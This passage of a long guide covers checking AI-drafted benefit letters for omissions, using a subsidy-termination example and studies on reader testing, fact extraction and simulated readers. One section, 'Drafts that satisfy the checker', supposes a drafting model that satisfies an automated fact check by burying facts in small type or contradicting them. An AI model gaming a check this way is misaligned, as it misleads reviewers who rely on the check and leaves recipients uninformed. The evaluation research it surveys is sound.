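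Of the three wrong answers to each question in that test, one is a plausible misreading of the key sentence, one uses something else in the passage, and one has no support in the passage. Agrawal and Carpuat added a fifth option for questions that the passage didn't answer. For question 6 in Reyes's case, the plausible misreading would be "It continues, because 2 March is before the deadline", and the extra option would be "The letter doesn't say", which lets a reader of Draft A report the gap instead of guessing.

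People answered 78.3% of the questions correctly from the originals, 77.2% from the human simplifications, 76.1% from the best system's text and 20.5% from the worst system's. Readers of the best system's text marked about 14% of questions unanswerable, which Agrawal and Carpuat treat as a sign of lost meaning. But readers of the human-written versions marked 12% to 14% unanswerable, apparently because some questions called for difficult inferences. An office that offers "The letter doesn't say" as an answer should therefore try its questions on a complete letter first, to learn how often people choose that answer when the letter does say.

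Agrawal and Carpuat acknowledge that their test doesn't measure completeness, since the questions cover only part of each passage. This is a serious limit for news articles but less so for letters, because an office can easily ask readers about every critical fact.

Most of those systems are obsolete. Guidroz and colleagues, at Google, later ran a far larger test, in which 4,563 people read original texts, versions that a Gemini model had simplified, or both. With the text in view, accuracy rose from 44.3% on the originals to 48.2% on the simplified versions. The gain was 14.6 points for biomedical articles and much smaller for most other subjects. Even with the simplified versions, people got more than half of the questions wrong. Each question had five options, so guessing would have scored 20%. Readers' confidence improved in more subject areas than their accuracy did, which is another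 reason not to ask people how well they understood.

In 2026, Chan and colleagues had 50 people question a chatbot about a medical study and then read a summary that a model had built around their questions. They understood this study better than other studies they had read about in expert-written summaries. However, everyone read the expert-written summaries first, so practice may explain some of the difference, and people may also have learned something from asking questions before they read the summary.

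### The European test for medicine leaflets

Since 2005, Europe has required companies to consult patients about the leaflet in a medicine box, to ensure that it is "legible, clear and easy to use". The usual method is a user test. *Developing and user testing new pharmacy label formats* (Tong, 2021) describes this as individual interviews with small numbers of lay people, repeated after each round of improvements.

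The official guidance describes one method. The company decides in advance what readers most need to know, as an office would with a fact inventory. An interviewer then asks perhaps 12 to 15 questions aloud, wording them differently from the leaflet so that people can't just match phrases, and watches where they get lost. The company revises the leaflet until a group of 10 does well enough, then tests the same version on 10 new people.

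*Making leaflets clearer* quotes the pass rule from the guidance, which is that 90% of readers can find the information and 90% of those can show that they understand it. Together, that makes 81% of all readers, and the guidance requires 16 out of 20. Each question has to pass separately, so good results on easy questions can't make up for a failure on a hard one.

This rule is sensible, but it has a large gap because the 16 successful readers can be different people for each question. On a test with five questions, each about a critical fact, four readers could fail the first, another four the second, and so on until all 20 had failed one. The letter would still pass, even though it hadn't fully informed anyone. An office should therefore also count the readers who got every critical question right.

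Two decades of testing have not made the leaflets reliably clear. According to a European Parliament summary, a European Commission report found that the language was often too complex, particularly for older people and weak readers. One possible reason is that companies must fit their text into an official template that, as Pander Maat and colleagues pointed out in 2015, nobody had tested on users. The European Medicines Agency is now revising the template, and Buch's *Update of the QRD template* (2025) lists better patient input in testing among the recommendations behind the revision. The EU has also just passed a new medicines law, but according to Arthur Cox's *EU Pharma Package* (2026), the existing rules apply until most of it takes effect, two years after it enters into force.

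The method also works for documents that explain official decisions. *European Public Assessment Report (EPAR) summaries for the public* (2013) tested a summary of how regulators had decided to approve a medicine on 40 members of the public, in four rounds of 10.

### How much a small sample proves

Ten readers are too few to show that nobody will misread the two deadlines in Draft B, even if all ten answer question 6 correctly.

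If a share *p* of all recipients would get the question wrong, the chance that *n* readers picked at random all get it right is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% standard asks how large *p* could be before a perfect result became too unlikely to believe, meaning a chance below 5%. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ to 0.05 gives:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Readers, all successful | The true failure rate could still be about |
|---|---|
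| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

Even with 20 perfect results out of 20, the letter could still mislead about 140 of every 1,000 tenants who receive it. Under the looser European rule, a leaflet that passes with 16 of 20 could have a true failure rate of about 40%. These are upper limits and the real rates are probably lower, but an office about to stop people's rent money should know that a test this small can't rule out failure rates this high.

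Small tests are much better at finding faults than at proving there are none. If a third of recipients would misunderstand the two deadlines, the chance that none of 10 test readers would do so is under 2%. If one in ten would, the chance is 35%, and the office could easily miss the problem. So when even one reader in 10 misunderstands a critical fact, it makes sense to fix the sentence and test again with new people, because the earlier readers already know the news.

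Twenty readers are also too few for an office to choose between two decent drafts. Guidroz and colleagues measured an improvement of about four percentage points, with thousands of participants. Few offices could afford a study that size for each template, which is part of the appeal of using language models as stand-in readers.

### Whom to recruit

The arithmetic holds only if the test readers are a random sample of the people who will get the letter, which they almost never are. Staff are the worst choice because they already know the news and the vocabulary. The European guidance also excludes doctors, nurses and pharmacists. It suggests looking for people who don't use written documents at work or who find written information difficult, on the grounds that a text the least able readers can use will help everyone.

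Most of the studies above instead tested people who were likely to find the text easier than the general public would. Agrawal and Carpuat accepted only native English speakers aged 18 to 60. Guidroz and colleagues excluded people who didn't use English as a primary language. Of the 38 actors in the discharge-letter study whose education is known, 63% had a university degree. Chan and colleagues started with 128 eligible people, of whom 50 finished, and they acknowledge that their readers may have been better at handling health information than the public. The people who didn't finish may well be the ones who would also stop partway through a long letter.

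The best readers for Reyes's letter would be tenants who receive the same subsidy and are not about to lose it. A tenants' association or a food bank could help find them. The office should include some tenants who read English as a second language and some who usually ask a relative to read their mail.

Even the right volunteers will be calmer than Reyes. A volunteer with a role card reads the letter from beginning to end because someone has asked her to, she knows that questions are coming, and her own rent is safe. Holderried and colleagues expect that real patients would understand less of both kinds of letter than their actors did, because actors can't reproduce the stress of being ill. That expectation is reasonable, but they didn't test it by measuring real patients' understanding.

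The closest experimental evidence is the study by Bonnefon and colleagues, in which students given a memory task were more likely to take a polite phrase at face value. Fear might have the same effect, but it could conceivably make some people read more carefully. Measuring fear's effect on how people read a letter would require giving the same text to people who are facing the loss and people who are not.

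Sending tenants a false termination letter to test their reaction would be cruel, but an office that already sends real ones can phone a sample of recipients a few days later and ask question 2, "What will happen if you do nothing?" These are the letter's intended readers, and they have read it as real news about themselves. The caller can also correct any misunderstanding, as long as the call comes early enough for the tenant to appeal and keep her payments.

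## Checking drafts by automated fact extraction

Twenty test readers can find the faults in a template, but an office that sends a thousand different letters can't gather readers for each one. Instead, it can have software compare each letter with its decision record before posting it. The comparison answers only the first of the four questions, whether each fact is in the text. That answer is also the most likely to vary between letters, because a language model may omit a different fact each time it writes one.

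### The procedure on Draft A

1. Turn the fact inventory into a blank form with one field per fact, and keep the correct answers in a separate file.
2. Give a language model, the *extractor*, the draft and the blank form, but not the decision record. For each field, it copies out the relevant words from the draft and writes an answer, or "not stated".
3. Compare each answer with the record. Ordinary code can compare dates and amounts, but a person or a second model has to compare wording.
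4. Report each fact as present, vague, wrong or missing. A *vague* answer fits the recorded fact but would fit other facts too. A *wrong* answer is definite and conflicts with the record.
5. Fail the draft if any critical fact comes out as anything but present.

An extractor that had seen the record could read the news into a vague sentence, as the sender does. A form field labelled "End date of the subsidy" would also reveal that the subsidy ends, so the labels need neutral wording such as "What happens to the subsidy" and "When".

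| Field | Record | Words in Draft A | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happens to the subsidy | It ends | "your housing support may be changing" | Vague |
| Amount | $640 a month | None | Missing |
| When | 1 March | "in the coming weeks" | Vague |
| Income counted | $3,410 a month | None | Missing |
| Limit and household size | $3,200, three people | None | Missing |
| Income form | Due 15 January, did not arrive | None | Missing |
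| Who decided | Eligibility unit | "our latest review" | Vague |
| Source of the income figure | Automated data match | None | Missing |
| Right to appeal | Yes | "You may have options" | Vague |
| Last day to appeal | 4 March | None | Missing |
| Where to take a challenge | Hearings office | "our caring team" | Wrong |
| Payments during an appeal | Continue if she appeals before 1 March | None | Missing |

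In Draft A, no facts are present, four are vague, one is wrong and seven are missing. The "wrong" rating is debatable, since the draft never says that the caring team hears appeals. But that team is the only contact it offers, and a tenant who took her appeal there would be in the wrong place. Vague and missing facts both fail the draft, but the writer fixes a vague fact by rewriting a sentence and a missing one by adding a sentence.

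Comparing field by field also catches errors that a simple text search would miss. If a draft mistakenly gave 1 March as the last day to appeal, a search for "1 March" would still find the date, but the form would show it in the wrong field.

### Recall, precision and averages

Two fractions describe how well a draft matches its record:

Recall = facts in the record that the draft states correctly ÷ facts in the record

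Precision = facts in the draft that match the record ÷ facts in the draft

Suppose the whole letter were "Your rent subsidy will end on 1 March." It contains two facts, both correct, so its precision is 100%. Its recall is 2 out of 12, or 17%.

Recall is the right measure for omissions, but a single recall score treats all facts alike. A letter scores 11 out of 12, or 92%, whether it omits the $640 or the appeal deadline. Reyes would hardly notice the first omission, but the second could lead her to miss her chance to appeal. Averaging over many letters makes such omissions even harder to see. If 900 letters are complete and 100 lack only the deadline, average recall still looks excellent at 99.2%.

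Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, measured how often an average coverage score misses an omission. They removed one fact at a time from notes of medical consultations and had software check about 38 facts per note. Coverage averaged 95.3% for complete notes and 92.9% for notes with an omission, which left very little room for a pass mark between them. A pass mark that flagged 2.1% of complete notes caught 7.6% of the notes with an omission. When the researchers instead used the same verdicts to flag any note in which the software judged a critical fact absent, they caught 20.6%, with the same rate of false alarms.

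The rule works only if someone has decided sensibly which facts are critical, and models are unreliable at that. Two models that graded the importance of the same details without written criteria agreed only slightly more than chance would predict (Cohen's kappa of 0.18). Two models using a written rubric reached 0.66. But when a physician regraded ten of the facts behind the flags raised with the rubric, the physician called only one critical at first, and six after reading the software's reasoning. The housing office can avoid the problem by marking the critical facts itself before any draft exists.

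### Four ways to match a fact

Dejl, Barry and colleagues (2025), in *Comprehensiveness Metrics for Automatic Evaluation of Factual Recall in Text Generation*, built and compared three ways to check whether a draft contains a fact, other than filling in a form. The table's last column gives the share of 50 samples in which a human check found no errors in a method's output.

| Method | How it would check the appeal deadline | Fully correct |
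|---|---|---|
| Filled fields | Fill in "Last day to appeal" from the draft and compare it with the record | Not tested |
| Question answering | Ask "By when must she appeal?" of both texts and compare the answers | 66% |
| Entailment | Split both texts into single statements and ask whether any in the draft implies "The last day to appeal is 4 March" | 48% |
| Direct judging | Give a model both texts and ask it to list what the draft covers and what it leaves out | 88% |

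The samples came from a collection of questions whose background texts contradict one another. Each answer drew on a known part of those texts, so the researchers could tell what it had left out. A larger automated comparison tested each method with five open models on two such collections. The best direct judge matched the expected results 85% of the time and the best question-answering version 81%. Question-answering results varied much less between models, which matters to an office whose supplier may replace the model without notice. With one model, direct judging sometimes missed a fact in a long text because the answer worded it differently.

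Dejl and colleagues think entailment did worst because it assesses each statement out of context. It is also slow, because their version compares statements in both directions and compares the record's statements with one another. For 12 facts and a draft of 12 statements, that would take 2 × 12 × 12 + 12 × 11 = 420 comparisons. An office with a fixed inventory needs only 12, because it can check whether the whole letter implies each fact.

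Entailment brings out a distinction that the other methods can blur. "Your subsidy will end" implies "your housing support may be changing", because ending is a change, but the second statement doesn't imply the first. The checker therefore has to test whether the draft implies the record. Draft A fails that test, though its "may be changing" would pass if the checker tested whether the record implies the draft.

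### Why a search for invented claims misses omissions

Many automated checks use the second form of the question because their developers were worried about models that make things up. They split a draft into claims and look for support for each one in the source. This tests precision, so the one-sentence letter about 1 March would get full marks. *COVERAGE-TRACE* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026) points out the underlying difficulty that missing information leaves no words in the text to inspect.

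Telling a model to look for omissions as well doesn't help much. Fox and colleagues gave eight versions of a model judge the consultation transcript and a note, and compared each judge's verdict on a faulty note with its verdict on the correct version. Guessing would rank the faulty note lower half the time. The judges ranked it lower in 79% to 94% of pairs when the fault was an added or altered statement, but in only 50% to 63% when it was an omission. The researchers tried asking explicitly about completeness, asking eight times and combining the answers, and having software rewrite the prompt. None of these produced a check usable on a single note.

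*AbsenceBench* (2025) found a similar weakness with a simpler task, in which models had to identify text removed from a document. They performed poorly, and did worse when less was missing. They improved substantially when a placeholder marked each gap, which fits the theory that attention mechanisms have trouble with gaps because there is nothing there to attend to. A checker can't insert placeholders because the locations of the gaps are unknown, but it can give the model a list of facts to look for, one at a time.

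Fox and colleagues got better results by having the facts listed before the note was checked. One method listed the facts in the transcript, checked each against the note, and flagged the note if a critical fact was missing. It caught 24.6% of the full set of 293 notes with an omission and wrongly flagged 2.7% of complete notes. A single prompt that told the model to list the facts and then check them caught 36.9%, with 6.2% false alarms, when the model had room to reason. Both results are poor, though much better than the eight judges'.

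Direct judging may have done so well for Dejl and colleagues partly because their prompt also asked for lists of covered and missing facts, whereas the eight judges returned one verdict or score for the whole note. The answers they tested could also leave out everything in one of the background texts, which is probably easier to notice than one fact missing from 38. A housing office that wants to use a direct judge should therefore give it the 12 facts and ask for a verdict on each.

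### Omission detectors and what researchers tested them on

COVERAGE-TRACE looks for omissions without asking a model for its opinion. It changes one fact in the source and measures whether the summary becomes less likely. For a summary S of T tokens (words or parts of words) and a source X, a language model supplies the average log-probability of the summary:

ℓ(S | X) = (1 ÷ T) × Σ log p(each token of S | X and the tokens before it)

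The method then compares the original source with the altered one:

Δ = ℓ(S | original source) − ℓ(S | altered source)

If someone changed the $3,410 in Reyes's record to $2,950, Draft B would become a much less likely summary of the record because it contains the original figure, so its Δ would be large. Draft A would be about as likely as before, so its Δ would be near zero, which suggests that it omits the amount.

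Karkehabadi and colleagues tested this on 80 pairs of meeting summaries that differed in one fact. Four open models had AUROC scores between 0.76 and 0.83 (0.5 is guessing) when averaging over up to three alterations per fact. The best method that only compared the texts scored 0.64. With a single alteration, the models scored between 0.71 and 0.78, but this fell to about 0.54 when the researchers swapped in alterations meant for other summaries, so the method responds to the particular fact.

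The method also responds to wording, since replacing a word in the source with a synonym shifts the probabilities too. After the researchers subtracted that effect, the scores fell to between 0.59 and 0.62. The method did best on quantities (0.89 with one model) and worse on the reasons for decisions (0.72). It succeeded in a case with "six years" but failed in a similar one, where it couldn't tell a summary with "two years" from one with "several years", a kind of substitution common in softened drafts.

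In *OmitEHR*, Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026) worked on a different problem. A hospital stay can produce hundreds of sentences of notes, with no list of the ones that matter. They trained a model on 5,000 admissions to predict which sentences clinicians would have included in their own summaries. For a new admission, the model picks the 100 sentences most likely to belong in a summary. A language model then checks whether the AI-written summary covers each one, and the system reports any that are missing.

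Two clinicians reviewed the ten top-ranked candidate omissions for each of 25 admissions, without knowing which system had found them. At least one clinician confirmed a mean of 5.6 omissions per summary from OmitEHR, compared with 3.3 from a pipeline that also used a language model to judge importance. Both clinicians confirmed a mean of 2.8 from OmitEHR and 0.7 from the other pipeline. OmitEHR cost 3 to 13 cents per summary and took under 20 seconds.

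These figures measure how many of the reported omissions were real. They don't show how many omissions the system missed, because finding out would have required the clinicians to read every record in full. The review also didn't include any facts that the summaries covered, so it can't show how readily the clinicians would have accepted a false alarm as a real omission.

The housing office has a short record and a ready inventory, so it doesn't need software to guess which facts matter. Training software on past letters could even do harm. Florida's old Medicaid notices left out the household's counted income, so a system trained on them would have learned to treat that fact as unimportant.

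Researchers tried all of these methods on summaries, notes or answers to questions. In *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages*, Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) checked drafts addressed to patients, which are closer to a letter. Their system gave a model the patient's message, the draft reply, information from the chart and up to five similar past exchanges. One physician labelled the errors in 100 drafts for comparison. The system found 64% of the broad types of error that the physician had marked, and left unmarked 92.5% of those the physician had not. Without the past exchanges, it found 58% of the types the physician had marked.

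The physician and the system also disagreed about what was wrong. The physician marked problems of clinical reasoning in 54 drafts, compared with the system's 36, and problems of communication or readability in 16, compared with the system's 32. An office that asked a model for a general list of errors might likewise get too many comments on style and too few on content. The drafts were ordinary replies to patients rather than bad news, and only some of the errors were omissions.

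### When the extractor decodes a euphemism

The text used to train language models presumably includes many letters that thank the reader, mention a review and then end something. Given "your housing support may be changing" in such a letter, an extractor may fill in "the subsidy ends". This matches the record, so the report marks the fact as present, and Draft A wrongly passes on its most important fact. Reyes, who may never have had such a letter before, would still not know that the subsidy is ending. A more capable model could make this mistake more often, because it is better at working out what a writer means.

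Some of the methods above have a version of this weakness. OmitEHR reports only source sentences that the summary doesn't cover, even indirectly. If the summary mentions a sentence's subject but leaves out a value or a date, the sentence counts as indirectly covered and OmitEHR doesn't report it. By that standard, a message saying the subsidy "may be changing" could cover "the subsidy ends on 1 March".

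Omissions are also harder to catch when traces of the fact remain elsewhere in the text. The single prompt that Fox and colleagues tested caught 53% of omissions when no trace of the fact remained in the note, but only 7% when another passage still restated it. The per-fact rule caught none of those. In Draft B, if someone deleted "on 1 March" from the sentence about the decision, the date would still appear in "If you appeal before 1 March, your payments will continue." An extractor could infer the end date from that sentence even though a worried reader may not.

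One obvious remedy is to make the extractor quote the draft word for word for each fact and have ordinary code confirm that the quotation is really there. This stops the extractor from inventing a sentence, but it doesn't stop it from over-interpreting a real one. Two stricter rules do better on Draft A:

| Rule | "your housing support may be changing" | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The quotation must appear in the draft | Passes | The answer can go beyond the quoted words |
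| The quotation must contain the recorded value or a listed equivalent, such as "end" or "stop" | Fails | Rejects plain wording that isn't on the list, and accepts "may end" |
| The quotation must not fit a different decision | Fails, because it also fits an increase to $655 | Someone has to think of the right alternative |

The last rule is based on COVERAGE-TRACE's idea of changing the fact and seeing whether the text still fits, but it doesn't need any probabilities. It also catches the other vague lines in Draft A. "In the coming weeks" would also fit an end date of 15 March, and the office could write "You may have options" to a tenant with no right of appeal. For "may end", the changed fact to test is that the office hasn't decided yet.

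Giving the model that applies this rule only the quotation and the alternative prevents it from inferring the news from the rest of the letter. But some good sentences depend on the sentences around them. For example, "Our eligibility unit made this decision" doesn't identify the decision, so the extractor has to quote the sentence before it as well. A strict rule on quotations will therefore wrongly flag some clear letters.

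An office can measure how often its extractor infers facts that a letter doesn't clearly state by writing 20 letters vague enough to announce either the renewal or the termination of a subsidy. The correct answer to "What happens to the subsidy?" is then always "not stated" or "unclear", so any definite answer is a guess. If guesses are common, the office needs stricter rules for the extractor, or an extractor that imitates a weaker reader.

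### What error rates mean for a thousand letters

A check that sounds accurate can still raise many false alarms and miss some bad drafts. Suppose a model drafts 1,000 letters, 100 of which lack a critical fact, and the check catches 90% of the bad drafts and wrongly flags 5% of the good ones. It flags 90 bad drafts and 45 good ones, so a third of its flags are false alarms. It also misses 10 bad drafts, and 10 households get a letter without a fact they badly need.

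The next table compares this invented check with the two methods that Fox and colleagues tested, using their results for critical omissions only.

| Per 1,000 drafts, 100 of them bad | Invented check | Checking each fact | Single prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad drafts caught | 90 | 40 | 59 |
| Good drafts flagged | 45 | 24 | 56 |
| Total flagged | 135 | 64 | 115 |
| Bad drafts sent | 10 | 60 | 41 |

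The housing office will probably do better than the results in the last two columns, because its letters are short and it doesn't have to find the facts in a transcript first. It won't know how much better until it measures its own check. It can do this by deleting a critical fact from letters it knows are complete and having someone confirm that the fact is gone. When Fox and colleagues tried to remove every trace of a fact from a note, only 71 of 126 attempts passed verification. Most of the others failed because the fact was still there in some form or the note no longer read naturally. The office should also try the check on real drafts, because the pass marks the researchers set using artificial omissions didn't carry over to notes from commercial products.

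False alarms become more likely as the number of facts grows. If the check wrongly reports each of 12 facts as missing 1% of the time, independently, it will flag a complete letter with probability 1 − 0.99¹², or about 11%. To keep that probability to 5%, the check can be wrong about each fact only 0.4% of the time. Restricting the automatic fail to critical facts therefore saves a lot of work. When Fox and colleagues also let less important facts trigger a flag, their method caught 59% of the omissions but flagged 36% of complete notes.

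The share of flags that are false alarms also rises as drafts improve. If only 10 of the 1,000 drafts lacked a critical fact, the hypothetical check would catch 9 of them and wrongly flag about 50 good drafts. Roughly five out of six flags would be mistaken, and staff might well stop taking them seriously.

### Drafts that satisfy the checker

An office can have the model rewrite each failed draft until one passes, which works if the failures are accidents. But suppose the instruction to be gentle makes the model leave out the same fact every time, and the check misses one bad draft in ten. If the check's mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one of ten bad drafts passes is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%, and the office would then post that draft. Allowing only one rewrite before a person takes over keeps the chance at 19%.

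Telling the model which facts are missing is more efficient, but it encourages the model to add them in any way that satisfies the form. Draft A could keep its warm paragraphs and add a line in small type at the bottom: "Ref: subsidy ends 1 March; inc. 3,410; lim. 3,200 (HH 3); appeal by 4 March." The extractor would find all of these facts. Another draft might state the decision plainly and then say, "There is nothing you need to do right now." Every field would still match, because the form has no field for contradictions.

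Dejl and colleagues advise caution in using their scores to directly improve a model's output. They also note that a completeness score can reward including misleading material from the source.

People who adjust the checker can fool themselves in a similar way. Fox and colleagues had software rewrite the prompt for their per-fact check. The best version gained 5.2 percentage points on the notes used to select it, but did 2.3 points worse than the original on notes the software had never used. An office that tunes its check on 50 old letters should therefore set aside another 50 to test the result.

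The office can also add a field for any sentence that contradicts the decision or discourages action. It can also run a second check whose results never go back to the drafting model. Reading a few of the approved letters is worthwhile but proves little. In the example above, 865 letters pass and 10 of them are bad, so a random sample of 50 would contain no bad letter about 55% of the time.

### How well people catch errors in AI drafts

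Hospitals usually rely on a clinician to read each draft before it goes to the patient. *LLM-Generated Lay-Language Protocols for Molecular Tumor Board Patients*, an evaluation of AI-drafted letters to cancer patients, notes that this arrangement assumes the reviewer will catch every critical error. The paper warns that automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily, may undermine this assumption.

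The most direct figure comes from a 2025 experiment by Biro and colleagues, described by Fox and colleagues, in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted patient messages containing planted errors. The physicians caught only about a quarter to a third of the omissions and about the same share of the factual errors. The model judges, by contrast, had particular difficulty with omissions.

*For the record*, a review of AI note-taking in dentistry and wider healthcare, cites more encouraging research, in which human review cut clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. That result may not apply to Reyes's letter, because a clinician who was in the room remembers what the patient said, while the person who approves the letter may never have seen her file.

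In *Editing with AI* (Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues, 2025), nine eye surgeons in India reviewed answers that GPT-4o had written to 144 common questions about cataract surgery. When they could edit the text directly, they changed only 34 of the 144 answers. Their edits included 39 deletions but only 14 additions. One surgeon would have told patients to wait two weeks before washing their hair, but he left in advice to wait one week because the answer was "not completely wrong".

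The study didn't count the errors the surgeons missed, and other doctors rated the reviewed answers as more accurate and more complete than those the surgeons wrote from scratch. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* notes that light editing may mean either that the model was accurate or that the reviewer was careless. An office therefore can't use the number of edits to judge how well its staff are checking.

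Chen and colleagues looked for errors remaining in the drafts that clinicians chose to use. Their system found 0.27 errors per draft, compared with 0.69 in the drafts that clinicians discarded, so clinicians avoided many of the worst drafts. Some omissions, such as failing to tell the patient when to seek urgent care, were slightly more common in the drafts they used. But the system found only 36 errors in the used drafts, so a difference of about one percentage point could be due to a single message.

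Reviewers should do better if they know what to look for. If the invented check marked its 135 flagged drafts only as "possible omission", and staff caught a third of the 90 with real omissions, as the physicians did at best, 60 of those would go out, plus the 10 bad drafts the check had missed. A flag that reads "Last day to appeal: not found; the record has 4 March" gives the reviewer one date to look for. The office can also show the completed form beside every draft, including those that passed, with the extractor's quotation next to each fact. A reviewer can then compare "may be changing" with "It ends" instead of having to notice that something is missing.

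## Using language models as stand-in readers

A *stand-in reader* is a language model that answers questions about a draft in place of a human reader. It should miss what people would miss, whereas an extractor should find every fact in a letter, however badly placed. Suppose a quarter of tenants reading Draft B would wrongly believe that an appeal on 2 March keeps their payments going. A good set of 100 stand-ins would then give that wrong answer about 25 times. If all 100 answered correctly, they would be excellent at extracting facts but useless for predicting what tenants would misunderstand.

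An office can question hundreds of stand-ins in the time it takes to recruit one tenant. The usual way to create one is to describe a person and tell the model to play that person. *DischargeBench* (2026), which tests AI tools that explain hospital discharge instructions, uses virtual patients whose low health literacy comes from a written description. These patients misread dosing intervals and pretend to understand when they are confused. A housing office could do the same by writing, "You are a worried tenant who finds official letters hard to follow."

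### Why a model told to read like a child understands too much

*Can LLMs Reliably Simulate Real Students' Abilities in Mathematics and Reading Comprehension?* (Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar, 2025) compared the answers of language models playing students with those of real students. The study used 489 multiple-choice questions from the US national school assessment, which publishes how many students in grades 4, 8 and 12 chose each answer. Eleven models answered the questions, first with no role and then as "an average student" of the right grade.

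To put models and students on one scale, the researchers used the Rasch model, a standard tool in educational testing. It gives each test-taker an ability θ and each question a difficulty b:

P(correct answer) = e^(θ − b) ÷ (1 + e^(θ − b))

The average student has an ability of 0, which is the 50th percentile, so a perfect imitation would score 50. These are some of the percentiles for reading:

| Model | Grade 4, no role | Grade 4, in role | Grade 12, no role | Grade 12, in role |
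|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-Mini | 99.3 | 99.9 | 86.7 | 86.8 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 99.7 | 61.8 | 68.3 | 43.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 94.3 | 67.9 | 83.9 | 55.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 98.2 | 5.2 | 77.9 | 30.2 |

The role made almost no difference to o3-Mini, but it lowered Qwen2.5-7B's performance too far, to near the bottom of the fourth grade. No combination of model and prompt matched the average student across both subjects and all three grades.

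Those models are old, but newer ones have the same problem. In *When a Kindergartener Solves Calculus*, Sarapat, Ruangtanusak and colleagues (2026) gave three small reasoning models roles ranging from kindergartener to university teacher. The models often sounded like their roles, but correctly answered 81% to 90% of the exam questions above their role's level. Telling them to reply "idk" to questions that were too advanced cut this to 37% and 43% for two of the models but left the third at 80%. A stronger intervention lowered the third model's score to 25%, the score expected from guessing, but also reduced its accuracy on questions within its role's level from 88% to 51%.

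This is probably because a role changes how a model writes more than what it infers. When it answers as a tenant, it has already worked out what the letter means and must predict which parts a tenant would have missed.

In *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models*, Zhang (2026) found a similar failure when models were given facts their characters couldn't know. Eleven open-weight models played game characters who couldn't hear or understand a conversation. The characters still revealed what people had said, 67 to 72 percentage points more often than guessing would explain, although most of the models could state correctly what the character had perceived. Five of six proprietary models rarely revealed the hidden facts. Leaving those facts out of the model's input stopped the leaks, so the housing office should never show a stand-in reader the decision record.

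The office can't withhold from a stand-in everything that a tenant wouldn't know. Like an extractor, the stand-in may work out what "your housing support may be changing" means by using knowledge that isn't in the prompt. *Glitter* (Černý, Kvapilíková and Cinková, 2026), a study of administrative documents, points out that some texts are highly predictable for a language model but incomprehensible to people.

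### Limiting what the model remembers

In *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough* (August 2026), Balog and Bakken tried restricting the model instead of describing a person to it. They used 71,789 answers that 2,359 Norwegian pupils aged 8 to 11 had given to questions about short texts. The pupils in the half of the sample used for comparison averaged 68.7%. Six models told to answer like a typical fifth-grader, who "may not always answer correctly", averaged between 95.6% and 98.5%. In both the GPT and Gemini families, the more capable model was less realistic.

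In the restricted version, the model first reads the text and writes down at most four facts. The software then removes the text, and the model answers from its notes alone. This reduced the gap between the simulated and real averages from 27–30 percentage points to 3–13, depending on the model.

A simulator can match people's average score and still fail on different questions. Balog and Bakken checked for this by correlating each question's difficulty for pupils with its difficulty for the simulated readers. The correlation between two halves of the pupils was 0.90, where 1 is perfect. The best simulator's correlation with the pupils was 0.46. That simulator showed the model the question before it took notes and allowed only two facts.

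Random guessing scored 0.41, presumably because a guesser does better on true-or-false questions than on questions with several boxes to tick, which the pupils also found hardest. Plain role-play scored lower, at 0.24 to 0.33.

A memory limit could also distort a comparison of Reyes's two letters. A model limited to four notes would lose some of Draft B's 12 facts but could keep everything in Draft A, which contains very little. The model also takes its notes with the whole letter in view, so its first note on Draft A might read "The subsidy is ending", which is more definite than the letter itself. The limit would then penalise the complete letter and leave the vague one's main fault undetected. An office that uses this method should read the notes as well as the answers, and discard any answer that rests on a note more definite than the letter.

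Balog and Bakken acknowledge that their simulated pupils store accurate paraphrases, while a real child may miss the point or misremember it. Their method doesn't simulate anxiety or tiredness either.

### Matching people's mistakes as well as their scores

Soós, Jiang and Wu (2026), in *KNOWLEDGEGAIN*, built a simulator around human errors. Their measure is simple:

Knowledge gain = share correct after reading − share correct before reading

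Thirty science and engineering undergraduates answered six questions on each of 30 research topics, before and after reading about it in a news article, a scientific abstract or a social-media post. Every question offered "I do not know" as an answer, which separates people who recognize that they don't know the answer from people who are confidently wrong.

The researchers then added features to a simulator one at a time, comparing its answers with the students':

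| | Correct | Wrong | "I do not know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Students** | 35.2% | 40.7% | 24.1% |
| Model answering directly | 91.6% | 8.4% | 0% |
| + five reader personas | 90.2% | 9.8% | 0% |
| + answering from memory notes | 77.6% | 22.4% | 0% |
| + "I do not know" option | 52.9% | 8.5% | 38.6% |
| + answers drawn by probability | 38.2% | 31.0% | 30.8% |

In the last step, the model assigns a probability to each possible answer, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. The personas, which most people would try first, made almost no difference.

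The fourth simulator in the table shows why an office should count wrong answers separately. It came much closer to the students on correct answers than the simpler versions did, but it rarely gave a wrong answer because it answered "I do not know" instead. An office that relied on it would miss the mistaken beliefs that stop tenants from phoning to ask.

The finished simulator matched the students' overall mix of answers well for articles and abstracts. It did worse on the social-media posts, the shortest and vaguest texts in the study, where too many of its answers were "I do not know." Draft A is more like those posts than like a news article.

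Soós and colleagues also used the simulator to select training examples for a model that writes science news. They then tested the model's articles on people, measuring the gain as a share of the improvement still possible. Readers gained 0.777 from the new articles and 0.719 from those of a strong rival system. The simulator correctly ranked the new articles higher, but it predicted gains of only 0.378 and 0.330. Its predictions for individual topics correlated weakly with the human results, and the researchers present it as an aid to development that doesn't replace testing on people.

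### Predicting which of two texts people will get more wrong

*Simulating Human Memory with Language Models* by Wang, Tomlin and colleagues (2026) contains the most relevant experiment for a housing office choosing between drafts. They first gave ten memory tasks to 50 people and nine models. People could repeat about seven digits on average, while every model could repeat 20. Reminding the models that human memory is limited had little consistent effect. Limiting them to four stored notes brought their scores closer to people's, but their mistakes still looked different.

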